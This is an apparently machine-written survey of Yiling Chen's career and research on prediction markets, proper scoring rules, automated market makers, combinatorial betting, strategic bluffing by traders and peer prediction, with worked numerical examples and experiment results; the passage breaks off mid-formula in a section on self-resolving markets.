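# Yiling Chen: Career and Research from Penn State and Yahoo! Research to Harvard

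## Education and doctoral research on prediction markets

Yiling Chen is Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science at Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences. She studies how to get people, and lately AI models, to report truthfully what they know, and how to combine their reports. Her doctorate dealt with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, so that the price can serve as a forecast. (Her early papers call them information markets.)

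Chen came to computer science from economics. She earned a bachelor's degree in economics from Renmin University of China in 1996 and a master's in finance from Tsinghua University in 1999. After less than a year as an auditor at PricewaterhouseCoopers China, she entered the economics doctorate at Iowa State University in 2000, then moved to Penn State's School of Information Sciences and Technology in 2001. Her dissertation, *Markets as an Information Aggregation Mechanism for Decision Support*, is dated December 2005. Chao-Hsien Chu and Tracy Mullen advised it jointly, and Anthony Kwasnica, an economist on the committee, introduced her to laboratory experiments. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for Chen lists the same title and advisers but wrongly gives the university as the University of Pennsylvania; the dissertation's title page names Penn State. She was then briefly an assistant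 professor at Framingham State College and, according to Penn State, a postdoctoral researcher at Yahoo! Research from 2006 to 2008.

### Prices and scores

A security, in this field, is a contract that pays according to how some event turns out. Chen uses the 2004 US presidential election as her example. A "Bush security" pays $1 if George W. Bush wins and nothing if John Kerry does. If Pr(W) is the probability that Bush wins, a share is worth on average

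1 × Pr(W) + 0 × (1 − Pr(W)) = Pr(W),

so a price of $0.60 reads as a 60% chance. Trading keeps the price near that figure. Someone with information that puts Bush's chances at one half expects 50 cents from a share, gains by selling at 60, and pushes the price down by doing so. The reading does need some assumptions: that attitudes to risk don't distort the price much, and that the market is short enough for interest not to matter. Other contracts give other quantities. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, also traded a security that paid $1 times a candidate's share of the vote, and its price estimates the expected share.

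One can also just ask a forecaster for a probability, and then the problem is to make honesty pay. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability they believe. The logarithmic rule pays ln p, the natural logarithm of the probability p that the forecaster gave to whatever then happens. Take a forecaster who believes that Bush has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% has an expected score of

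0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611.

Reporting 90% scores better if Bush wins (−0.105 instead of −0.357) but much worse if Bush loses (−2.303 instead of −1.204), and the expected score falls to −0.765. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) has slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster honestly reports q. The scores are never above zero, but adding a constant makes the typical payment positive without changing the incentive. Chen used this rule only to grade forecasts in her dissertation, but her later work also uses it to run automated market makers.

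### A model of how traders pool information

The theoretical part of the dissertation starts from a 2003 model by Joan Feigenbaum, Lance Fortnow, David Pennock and Rahul Sami. In their model, each trader knows one piece of the true state of the world, so all the traders together know the whole state. Chen instead gave each trader a noisy clue, so even the pooled clues leave some doubt, a condition economists call aggregate uncertainty.

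The market runs in rounds. In each round, every trader offers one share for sale and bids what they think a share is worth, given their clue and the prices so far. The price is the average bid, and traders see it but not each other's bids before bidding again. Applying older theorems on common knowledge, Chen showed that the price settles after finitely many rounds at a value on which all the traders agree. With n traders, this takes at most n rounds, because each informative round removes at least one dimension from the n-dimensional space of possible clue combinations. This happens because the price is an average, so each new price confines the possible combinations to a flat slice of that space.

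The best price such a market can reach is the one the traders would agree on if they told each other their clues. With two traders, an even prior and clues that are right 80% of the time, two favourable clues should put the price at 0.94. But the market does not always reach that price. In one example, the state of the world is two coin flips, and the security pays if they match. Each trader's clue is 1 with probability 0.9 if both flips are 1, with probability 0.1 if both are 0, and with probability 0.5 if they differ. A single clue leaves the chance of a match at one half, so both traders bid 0.50 whatever they have seen, and the price reveals nothing and never moves. If they had shared their clues and found two 1s, they would have put the chance at 0.62. In a second example, Chen changes one number, so that the clue is 1 with probability 0.1 when the first flip is 0 and the second is 1.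 Two traders who both hold a 1 then open at 0.625, infer each other's clues from the price, and reach the fully informed price of 0.76 in the second round.

The coin example overturns one of Chen's earlier results. In June 2004, Chen, Mullen and Chu announced a proof in *Theoretical Investigation of Prediction Markets with Aggregate Uncertainty* that the market reaches the best price within two rounds whenever the traders' clues are independent and identically distributed given the state. The clues in the coin example meet this condition, but the market gets stuck. In the dissertation, Chen left the conditions for success open. In the journal version, *An in-depth analysis of information markets with aggregate uncertainty* (2006), Chen, Mullen and Chu again asked whether the market converges, how fast, and how good the result can be.

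The dissertation also makes a mistake in its use of the coin example. Feigenbaum and colleagues had proved that, without noise, the market always finds the right answer if the payoff is a "weighted threshold" function, meaning that the security pays when some weighted sum of the bits reaches 1. Chen cites the coin example as evidence that noise destroys this guarantee, but "the flips match" is not a weighted threshold function, because two zeros match and any weighted sum of two zeros is zero. Her conclusion is still correct, as a different example shows. In this example, the security pays if a single flip is 1, the first trader's clue is pure chance, and the second trader's clue differs from the first with probability 0.9 if the flip is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0. Each clue alone is worthless, so the price stays at 0.50, even though the two together are 90% reliable.

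### Laboratory markets

All of this assumes that traders bid exactly what they believe and infer perfectly from prices. To test how closely real people fit these assumptions, Chen ran eleven sessions at Penn State with five students in each. Each session had eight trading periods of two to ten rounds. In every period, each trader received a private clue, G or B with equal chance, and the security paid either 150 or 50 experimental dollars (80 to the US dollar). In five sessions it paid 150 if most of the five clues were G, and in the other six if the number of G clues was odd.

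The 2003 model makes different predictions for the two securities. With the majority security, a trader who holds a G needs at least two more Gs among the other four traders for a majority, which has probability 11/16, and should bid 118.75. A trader with a B should bid 81.25. The average bid then reveals the number of Gs, and the price should jump to the true payoff in the second round. With the odd-number (parity) security, a single clue gives a trader no information about the payoff, so everyone should bid 100 and the price should stay there.

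Prices differed significantly from these predictions in all eleven sessions. They also differed from the predictions of two older models, one in which traders act as if they knew every clue and one in which they use only their own. The effect did appear in a weaker form. The average gap between price and payoff ran from 28 to 48 in the majority sessions and from 44 to 56 in the parity sessions, where ignoring all the clues would give a gap of 50. A rank test on the eleven sessions gives p = 0.028. In the majority markets, the price came within 25 of the payoff in 6 of 40 periods in the first round and 17 of 40 in the last. In the parity markets, the count rose from 4 to 5 out of 48. Chen's chi-square tests on these counts give stronger results (p = 0.006 for the last round), but they treat the periods as independent even though the same five people traded in all eight periods of a session,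 so the test on whole sessions is safer.

The traders' bids help explain the weak result. Only 13 of the 200 opening bids in the majority markets were close to the correct values. About 47% were on the correct side of 100, but 42% of bids in the parity markets fit the same pattern, even though the clue there doesn't indicate a correct side. Traders also generally bid low. Chen suggests they may have done so because a low bid can reduce the price for a buyer and leaves the trader holding less of a risky asset.

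She also concluded that traders learned from prices, because they moved their bids towards the last price. For 45 of the 55 traders, the correlation between the change in bid and the gap between the last price and their last bid was above 0.5. This is poor evidence of learning, because both quantities subtract the last bid and so correlate automatically. Five people drawing their bids at random in every round would show a correlation of about 0.63.

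### Markets against pooled opinions

An opinion pool is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The linear pool takes their arithmetic mean. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. If two experts say 50% and 90%, the linear pool gives 70% and the logarithmic pool gives 75%. Either pool can give some people more weight than others.

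In her acknowledgments, Chen dates her collaboration with David Pennock on this subject to the summer of 2004. Pennock had been at Yahoo! since that January, according to his directory entry, *David Pennock*, on The Org. The work became chapter 5 of the dissertation and a paper at EC, then called the ACM Conference on Electronic Commerce. *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) compared the two approaches on 210 National Football League games from September to December 2003. The market forecasts were the last prices before noon on game day at TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. The opinions came from 1,966 entrants in ProbabilityFootball, a free online contest with the same noon deadline. The contest scored each entry as 100 − 400 × (probability given to the loser)², which is also a proper scoring rule.

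| Forecast | Favourites that won (of 210) | Mean absolute error | Mean quadratic score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures | 142 | 0.425 | 15.4 | −0.614 |
| TradeSports | 137 | 0.428 | 15.3 | −0.612 |
| Linear pool, everyone | 144 | 0.429 | 13.1 | −0.626 |
| Logarithmic pool, everyone | 144 | 0.402 | 10.0 | −0.655 |
| Logarithmic pool, weighted by past score | 143 | 0.406 | 10.4 | −0.650 |
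| Logarithmic pool, best 200 | 141 | 0.427 | 12.4 | −0.632 |

Always forecasting 50% would score 0.5, 0 and −0.693 on the last three measures, so every method provided some information, but not much. The logarithmic pool of everyone comes first on absolute error and last on the other two. Chen and colleagues attributed this to its bolder forecasts, which are penalised more heavily when they are wrong. Absolute error, here the probability given to the losing team, is not a proper score, because someone who believes a team has a 70% chance of winning minimises their expected error by claiming 100%. The other two measures are more trustworthy, and the markets do slightly better on both.

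The lead was not statistically significant. The researchers randomly swapped forecasts between pairs of methods 10,000 times, and none of the actual differences in the means was unusual compared with those from the random swaps. They concluded that the markets were as accurate as the pools. But a test on one season of one sport can miss a modest real difference. The researchers also chose which pools to compare after looking at results on the same games, which may make the pools look more accurate than they were. The contest gave prizes only to the top few, so some entrants had reason to gamble rather than report what they believed.

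An earlier comparison by Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and Galebach (2004) had found NewsFutures significantly more accurate than the average contestant. That average came from the contest website, which counted anyone who skipped a game as predicting 50%. Chen and colleagues left those people out, which improved the linear pool enough that the difference was no longer significant.

The plain average did surprisingly well among the pools. Its accuracy levelled off at about 200 people, and adding entrants with negative scores did no harm. Giving more weight to people with good records did not help much, though the researchers said this might be because they had tried only one weighting formula. Later evidence is mixed. *Prediction Without Markets*, which covers football, baseball and films, also found that simple methods do about as well as mature markets. In the forecasting tournament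 behind *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, market prices beat the plain average of individual forecasts. Team forecasts beat the market, but only after statistical treatment that included weighting by past performance.

### Designing a market

The dissertation ends with a seven-stage guide to building a prediction market, from deciding whether a market suits the problem to running it. Chen based the guide on existing research and cases and did not test it. According to the guide, a market suits a problem when the knowledge is scattered or when people have reasons to hide it. At Hewlett-Packard, for example, the marketing staff probably knew the most about future printer sales, but they forecast low because their bonuses grew with the amount by which sales beat the forecast. The company's internal markets were more accurate than the official forecast 15 times out of 16. Besides informed people,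 a market needs people who trade for fun, out of overconfidence or to hedge, because in theory rational and informed traders refuse to trade with each other.

She compares trading rules by who bears the risk. An ordinary double auction only matches buyers with sellers, so it costs the operator nothing, but trading stalls when few people take part. A market maker who is always ready to trade solves that problem but faces potentially unlimited losses. Under Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, anyone may change the current forecast and a scoring rule sets the payment, which caps the operator's loss. Pennock's dynamic pari-mutuel market, which combines features of racetrack betting and a stock exchange, needs only a fixed sum to start. Innovators Under 35's *David Pennock* notes its use in Yahoo!'s Tech Buzz game.

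Chen spent the summer of 2005 at Yahoo! Research before finishing her doctorate. She next set out to explain why traders in real markets are biased, trade with each other when in theory they shouldn't, and still produce accurate prices.

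## Yahoo! Research, 2006–2008: pricing bets and the ways traders game prices

At Yahoo! Research, Chen took a different approach to the question of why people trade. She and her colleagues studied markets whose operator is willing to lose a fixed sum. This subsidy gives even fully rational traders a reason to take part, because on average there is money to win.

Chen worked in Yahoo!'s New York office. *Predicting Uncertain Outcomes Using Information Markets*, a paper she revised with Chu and Mullen in April 2006, already gave her address as Yahoo!'s on West 18th Street. Pennock, her collaborator since the summer of 2004, worked there too, as did Daniel Reeves. Lance Fortnow, then at the University of Chicago and later at Northwestern, did part of his work with them at Yahoo!, as did Nicolas Lambert of Stanford and Jennifer Wortman of the University of Pennsylvania, who later published as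 Jennifer Wortman Vaughan. Sharad Goel and John Langford each wrote a 2008 paper with Chen.

Yahoo! had its own market, the Tech Buzz game, and the group's papers describe ways any large company might use one. For example, employees could trade a security that pays $1 if a product launches on time, and its price would combine what managers, developers and assistants each know. Chen also worked on advertising, which was closer to Yahoo!'s main business. Her entry in the dblp computer science bibliography, *Yiling Chen 0001*, lists a 2008 paper on sharing online advertising revenue with consumers.

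### A market that always quotes a price

Trading stalls when few people take part, partly because posting an offer reveals information with little chance of gain. An automated market maker is a program that takes the other side of every trade, so an informed person can trade even when no one else is trading, and people can trade through it without being online at the same time.

Most of the group's work on such programs used the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the version of Robin Hanson's loss-limiting design that is built on the logarithmic scoring rule. It sells one security for each of n possible outcomes, and each share pays $1 if its outcome happens. If traders hold q₁ shares of the first security, q₂ of the second and so on, the program computes

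C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)),

where b is a positive number that the operator chooses. A trade costs the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The current price of security i is the slope of C with respect to qᵢ:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

The prices always add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

With two outcomes and b = 100, C is 100 ln 2 = 69.31 before anyone trades, and both prices are 0.50. Buying 50 shares of the first security raises C to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.41, so the shares cost $28.09, or about 56 cents each, and the price rises to about 0.62. If the first outcome happens, the trader receives $50 and makes $21.91. The logarithmic scoring rule would pay the same amount for improving the forecast, since 100 ln(0.6225/0.5) = 21.91. A trader who believes the chance is 70% and will trade only once does best by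 buying about 85 shares, which raises the price to 0.70.

The operator can lose at most b ln n, which is $69.31 in this example. Traders have paid C(q) − b ln n in total, and if outcome i happens the operator pays them qᵢ, which is never more than C(q). If someone buys 1,000 shares of the outcome that then happens, they pay $930.69 and receive $1,000, so the operator loses almost exactly the maximum. A larger b makes the market deeper but increases the operator's possible loss. With b = 1,000, the purchase of 50 shares would move the price only to about 0.51, but the operator could lose up to $693.15.

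Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, a paper they had presented at a conference in 2007, asked which other market makers have limited losses. They imagined an operator with a utility function, which describes how much the operator values each amount of money, and a fixed belief about the outcomes. This operator adjusts prices so that its expected utility never changes. If it has collected C dollars and owes qⱼ dollars under outcome j, then

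π₁u(C − q₁) + π₂u(C − q₂) + … + πₙu(C − qₙ) = constant,

where πⱼ is its belief about outcome j. Putting in the utility u(m) = −e^(−m/b) with equal beliefs, and solving for C, gives Hanson's formula up to a constant. So the LMSR behaves like a trader with a particular, constant aversion to risk.

In this framework, the operator's loss is limited exactly when the utility function either is defined only down to some minimum amount of money, or has an upper bound but no lower bound. The LMSR meets the second condition. Its utility can't rise above zero however much money comes in, so gains under one outcome can't make up for unlimited losses under another. A risk-neutral operator meets neither condition. Chen and Pennock also showed that a large family of utility functions matches a known family of scoring rules, so a designer can translate between the two. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel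 Information Market Design* (2009) later derived the LMSR and its loss limit from a utility function too, but one defined on the operator's profits under all the outcomes together.

One member of the family, a market maker with logarithmic utility, was new. With the same maximum loss of $69.31 as in the example, its price rises from 0.50 to 0.67 when a trader buys 50 shares, compared with 0.62 under the LMSR. Its price moves less near the extremes, where going from 0.95 to 0.96 takes about 39 shares, compared with 23 under the LMSR. Chen and Pennock proved that this trade-off is unavoidable among market makers that treat the outcomes alike and have smooth prices. If two different designs of this kind have the same maximum loss, neither is at least as deep as the other at every price.

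They also found the least an operator must risk to provide a given depth. In a two-outcome market whose price never moves by more than a quarter of a cent per share, the operator must risk at least $50. An operator using the LMSR with b = 100 meets that standard by risking $69.31, which leaves only a little room for improvement.

### Bets on combinations

At a racetrack, bets on a horse to win go into one pool and bets on it to finish in the top two go into another. Heavy betting on the horse to win doesn't directly change its odds in the second pool, although logically it should. A combinatorial market handles all such bets together, as bets on the full finishing order.

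The difficulty is the number of possible orders. Three horses can finish in 6 orders, five in 120, ten in 3,628,800 and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion. Few people would want to bet on one exact order of twenty horses, and no computer can store a price for each. Chen and her co-authors therefore looked for betting languages, or restricted sets of bets, that traders would find useful and a computer could handle.

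In *Betting on Permutations*, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2007) began with an auctioneer who accepts only sets of bets on which the auctioneer can't lose money overall. Suppose one person offers 70 cents for a share paying $1 if horse B comes first or second in a three-horse race, and another offers 70 cents for a share paying $1 if B comes third. The auctioneer collects $1.40, pays out $1 whatever the result and keeps 40 cents. With many bets, such matches are harder to find because the auctioneer has to check every finishing order for a possible loss.

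For subset bets, such as "A finishes second, fourth or fifth" or "A, B or D finishes second", the auctioneer can find the most profitable safe match without listing all the orders. The auctioneer's payout under a given order is a sum of amounts, one for each horse in its position. Finding the most expensive order is therefore like assigning workers to jobs, a problem with well-known fast solutions, and the auctioneer can find the best match by solving it repeatedly. If the auctioneer may accept part of a bet, the computing time grows only as a polynomial (a fixed power) of the size of the problem.

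Finding the best match among pair bets, such as "A beats B", is NP-hard, even though n horses allow only n(n − 1) such bets. A fast method would also solve a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The researchers drew each bet as an arrow from one horse to another and showed that solving the auctioneer's problem would also solve an older one, finding the fewest arrows to delete so that no loops remain.

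Some matches are still easy to find. If people bet that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at most two of them can win, so the auctioneer can safely accept all three bets if the prices total at least $2. A computer can search for profitable loops like this quickly, but searching only for loops misses some matches. In one example with nine bets, every loop loses money on its own, but accepting all nine bets guarantees a profit of 44 cents.

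Chen, Fortnow and colleagues noted in *Combinatorial Betting* (2007) that when traders spread their bets over so many possibilities, there may be no bets to match, even with a good matching method. A market maker avoids this problem, and the subsidy is affordable. Running the LMSR on all 2^50 possible state-by-state results of a US presidential election risks no more than running fifty separate markets, because b ln(2^50) is fifty times b ln 2.

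It also carries information from one bet to another. Suppose someone buys 50 shares of "A finishes first" in a three-horse race with b = 100. The price of that bet rises from 0.33 to 0.45, "B finishes first" falls to 0.27, and "B finishes second" rises to 0.36 because B can come second when A wins.

The obstacle is computing the prices. In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved that LMSR pricing is #P-hard even if the only bets allowed are of the form "A finishes in position j". A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle, which can be much harder than finding one.

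The proof uses a table with a row for each horse and a column for each position. Each cell contains e^(q/b), where q is the number of shares sold on that horse finishing there. The weight of a finishing order is the product of the cells it uses. The price of a bet is the total weight of the orders in which it wins divided by the total weight of all orders, which is the permanent of the table. Leslie Valiant had proved in 1979 that computing permanents is #P-hard, and Chen and colleagues showed how to recover one from a short series of market prices. They used similar arguments for pair bets and for bets on two yes-or-no events.

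| Allowed bets | Matching by a risk-free auctioneer | Exact LMSR prices |
|---|---|---|
| A horse finishes in one of several positions | Fast if bets can be split | #P-hard |
| One horse beats another | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Two yes-or-no events both happen | Hard if bets can't be split | #P-hard |
| A team reaches a given round of a knockout tournament | – | Fast |

Chen, Goel and Pennock presented the tournament result in 2008 at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. A knockout tournament with 64 teams has 63 games, so there are about 9 quintillion possible sets of results. If traders bet only on how far teams advance, the market maker can store its prices as a Bayesian network, a set of small linked tables of probabilities, and update them in polynomial time. They also showed that pricing is NP-hard for a much more general betting language.

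These hardness results concern exact prices in the worst case, so they don't rule out approximations. For subset bets, Chen and colleagues adapted a method from machine learning. It keeps a table of each horse's chance of finishing in each position, with every entry starting at 1/n. After a trade, it multiplies the affected entries by e^(q/b), then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1.

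If the program breaks trades into very small pieces, the operator's maximum loss approaches bn ln n. For ten horses and b = 100, that is about $2,303, compared with $1,510 for the exact LMSR. Separate markets for each position would risk the same $2,303, but their prices could contradict each other. With larger pieces, the maximum loss can grow with the amount of trading.

### When honesty pays

Under the LMSR, someone who trades only once does best by moving the price to what they believe, but someone who can trade again might do better by misleading the others first. *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, a 2007 paper by Chen, Reeves, Hanson and colleagues, distinguished two ways of doing this. A bluffer bets against their own information, then profits by correcting the mistakes this causes. A reticent trader waits, or moves the price only part of the way to their belief.

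Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami at the University of Michigan had been studying the same problem independently. The two groups combined and extended their results in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009). They found that the answer depends on how the traders' clues are related.

In one case, the truth is already fixed and produces the clues. For example, a factory has used either good or bad materials, and each customer sees whether their own product breaks. Someone who already knows the quality of the materials can't predict one breakage any better by learning of another. In the other case, the clues are independent and together produce the outcome, as votes produce an election result.

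The difference affects whether traders prefer to go first. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a clue that is right 80% of the time, as in the example from Chen's dissertation, and that they trade honestly, once each, in an LMSR with b = 100. The first trader expects to make $19.27 and the second $12.65, because the clues overlap and the first trader takes much of the profit. Suppose instead that each sees one fair coin, and the market asks whether both coins are heads, starting at the correct price of 0.25. The first trader then expects to make $21.58 and the second $34.66, because knowing one coin makes information about the other more valuable.

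This explains how Alice behaves when she trades first, then Bob trades, then she trades again. By the end the price reflects both clues, so the total profit is fixed and Alice does best by leaving Bob as little as possible. With clues like the product breakages, she does that by revealing everything at once. Chen and colleagues proved that in that case immediate honesty is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no trader gains by switching to another. This holds for any finite number of traders and rounds, and when trading can go on forever. With independent clues like votes, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium, and if trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades.

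The coin market shows how a bluff works. Suppose Alice has tails, so she knows the answer is no. If she honestly moves the price from 0.25 to 0, she makes $28.77. If she pretends to have heads, she moves it to 0.50 and loses $40.55 on that trade. When Bob has heads, he raises the price further, and she then profits by pushing it down to 0. If Bob believed her completely, he would raise the price to 1 and her profit would be unlimited.

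So Bob has to be suspicious. In the equilibrium the researchers found, Alice follows an honest strategy two-thirds of the time and otherwise acts as if she had heads, whatever she saw. Bob, if he has heads, raises the price only to 0.75. Alice then makes $138.63 on her second trade half of the time, which brings her average profit from bluffing to $28.77, the same as from honesty. This equilibrium assumes that Alice can choose only between those two strategies, but the proof that honesty fails doesn't need that assumption.

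The University of Michigan publicised its researchers' work in *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* (2008). It is harder to say how common bluffing would be in practice, because the theorems assume that traders are indifferent to risk and know exactly how everyone's clues are related. The theorems also leave out clues that fit neither pattern, which probably include much of what real traders know. Studies of price manipulation in ordinary prediction markets, without a market maker, had given mixed results, and several found the prices hard to manipulate.

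To discourage bluffing, Chen and colleagues proposed a discounted LMSR, in which later trades count for less, so traders lose money by waiting to correct a bluff. They proved that when traders' clues are independent, the price in every equilibrium approaches the fully informed price, and a standard measure of the remaining error shrinks exponentially. But discounting also reduces the reward for information that traders only receive late.

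Traders also had reason to be reticent in Pennock's dynamic pari-mutuel market, the design behind Tech Buzz. In that market, winners share the money that everyone has bet, so later purchases of the winning security reduce what each earlier share pays. Chen and colleagues considered a market that starts at a probability of one half, and a trader who believes the outcome has probability p and expects someone with perfect information to trade next. If p is above one half, the trader should move the market's probability only to p², or not trade at all if p² is below one half. Someone who is 80% sure would stop at 64%, and someone who is 70% sure would stay out. This can matter whenever a market stays open after some people have learned the result.

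### Wagers without a subsidy

Chen also worked on betting in which the participants' own stakes cover all the payments, so the operator provides no subsidy and takes no risk. Lambert, Langford, Wortman, Chen, Reeves, Yoav Shoham and Pennock presented a paper on this, *Self-financed wagering mechanisms for forecasting*, at EC in 2008. Removing the subsidy brings back the theoretical objection that fully rational people shouldn't bet against each other when there is no outside money to win. dblp lists a 2015 journal article by the same seven authors, *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*.

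## Research at Harvard on rewarding truthful answers

At Harvard, Chen continued her work on market makers and began studying how to reward people for answering questions honestly when nobody can check their answers.

### Market makers that learn

In her first years at Harvard, Chen's research linked prediction markets to a machine learning problem called learning from expert advice. In this problem, an algorithm follows N experts for T rounds. In each round it gives the experts weights that sum to 1, each expert then incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm incurs the weighted average of those losses. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if an adversary chooses the losses.

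A standard algorithm of this kind, Weighted Majority, makes each weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is a learning rate. LMSR prices are proportional to e^(q/b), which is nearly the same formula. In *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, Chen and Vaughan (2010) showed that the resemblance extends to every market maker with a suitable cost function.

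| In the market | In the learning problem |
|---|---|
| Possible outcome | Expert |
| Price of its security | Weight on the expert |
| Sale of shares | Loss suffered by the expert |
| Limit on the operator's loss | Limit on regret |

When an expert does badly, the algorithm simulates a small sale of that expert's security, and the lower price becomes the expert's new weight. If the operator can lose at most B, and φ limits how sharply prices respond to trades, the regret is at most √(2BφT). For the LMSR, B is b ln N and φ is 2/b, so b cancels and the regret is at most 2√(T ln N). With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 303, or 0.03 per round. In 2008, Chen and colleagues had done the reverse, deriving the LMSR's loss limit from the regret limit of Weighted Majority.

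Chen and Vaughan also proved that choosing a convex cost function for a market is the same as choosing a regularizer for a learning algorithm, a penalty usually added to keep the algorithm's weights from jumping. Without a regularizer, the simplest algorithm puts all its weight on the expert with the lowest loss so far, and an adversary can easily exploit it. Suppose two experts lose ½ and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, and so on. From the second round, the algorithm always backs the expert who is about to lose, so it loses about twice as much as either expert. Under this correspondence, the LMSR gives Weighted Majority, and a market built on the quadratic scoring rule gives online gradient descent, another well-known algorithm.

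Chen and Vaughan suggested that this helps explain why such markets forecast well, since the market maker treats trades as training data. But the theorem doesn't prove that prices are accurate. It holds for any sequence of losses, so it would also hold for a market full of ill-informed traders.

That work assumed one security for each outcome, which is impractical when there are trillions of outcomes. In *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) instead designed a market maker to fit whatever securities the operator wants to sell. They listed five conditions a reasonable market maker should meet. For example, splitting a purchase into parts shouldn't change its cost, and no trade should guarantee a profit. They proved that any market maker that meets all five must use a convex cost function, and that its possible prices must be exactly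 the weighted averages of the securities' payoffs under the different outcomes.

Suppose a market on a three-horse race offers three bets, "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", each paying $1 if it wins. One or two of them win in every finishing order, so their prices must add up to between $1 and $2. If each cost 70 cents, a trader could sell one of each for $2.10 and never pay out more than $2.

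With many horses, the full list of such restrictions becomes unmanageable. Abernethy and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule against guaranteed profits. Their market maker can price pair bets quickly, although computing exact LMSR prices for those bets is #P-hard. They also designed an efficient market for predicting where an object will land on a sphere, which has infinitely many possible outcomes. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) cites the 2013 journal version.

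### Paying people by comparing their answers

All these markets need an outcome to settle the bets. Many useful questions, such as whether a restaurant is good or a post breaks a website's rules, don't have one. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's.

Suppose that Ann and Ben eat at the same restaurant, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a pleasant meal with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. A review site pays Ann as follows, and pays Ben by the same rule:

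| | Ben reports "pleasant" | Ben reports "unpleasant" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports "pleasant" | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Ann reports "unpleasant" | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If Ann had a pleasant meal, the chance that Ben did too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If Ben is honest, she expects $1.05 from telling the truth and $0.59 from lying. After an unpleasant meal, she expects $0.91 from telling the truth and $0.55 from lying. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays each $0.98 on average.

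But suppose Ben reports "pleasant" whatever he ate. Ann then gets $1.50 for reporting "pleasant" and $0.30 for anything else, so both always reporting "pleasant" is also an equilibrium, and it pays more than honest reporting. The site learns nothing from these reports. No payment rule can completely rule out such uninformative equilibria, because the rule compares reports only with each other, not with the truth.

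The payments in this example come from *Trick or Treat* (2014), a paper by Gao, Mao and colleagues, including Chen. Miller and his co-authors had argued that people would probably settle on honesty anyway, because they can't easily coordinate or because they prefer not to lie. Gao and colleagues found little evidence for this, so they ran the first controlled online experiment on the question.

They recruited more than 3,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Players imagined that they were children trick-or-treating at a house of type A or type B, chosen with equal probability. The two types gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each child secretly received one candy. A clown then asked all the children which kind they had received and paid them by comparing their claims. Players knew from the instructions that they could claim either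 candy. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims from earlier rounds. Everyone received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

| Treatment | Players per game | Rounds | Games analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 103 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 104 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 103 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 103 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 411 |

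The analysis covered games with a total of 1,856 players. With at least four players, a designer can make unanimous false reports unattractive. One such rule pays a player most for agreeing with the majority but not with everyone. If all four players make the same claim, each gets $0.15, while honesty pays $0.50 on average. Another rule lets any player gain by deviating from a unanimous claim, but it still leaves an uninformative equilibrium in which three players always claim one candy and the fourth always claims the other.

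The researchers used a hidden Markov model to infer each player's strategy, which could change during play, from the sequence of claims. When uninformative equilibria paid more than honesty, most players coordinated on one of them. When the payment rule removed the equilibria in which all players made the same claim, or made them pay less, players avoided those equilibria but still didn't become honest. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful.

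Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm where answering honestly takes about as much effort as scheming. That condition matters because an honest answer took no effort in the game, but a thoughtful restaurant review takes some, and people paid a flat fee might not bother. Players also had the same partners for twenty or thirty rounds, which made coordination easier than it would be among strangers who review one item each.

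The result drew attention to which equilibrium people choose. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, noted that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium and looked for ways to make it the natural choice. Chen's group turned to the effort that good answers require. In Liu and Chen's *Sequential Peer Prediction*, the person buying the answers learns over time how much to pay for good work.

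### A market that settles itself

A more ambitious reply came from Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. In their market, people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last report then takes the place of the outcome. If it gives the event probability r, a person who moved the forecast from p to q receives

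r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

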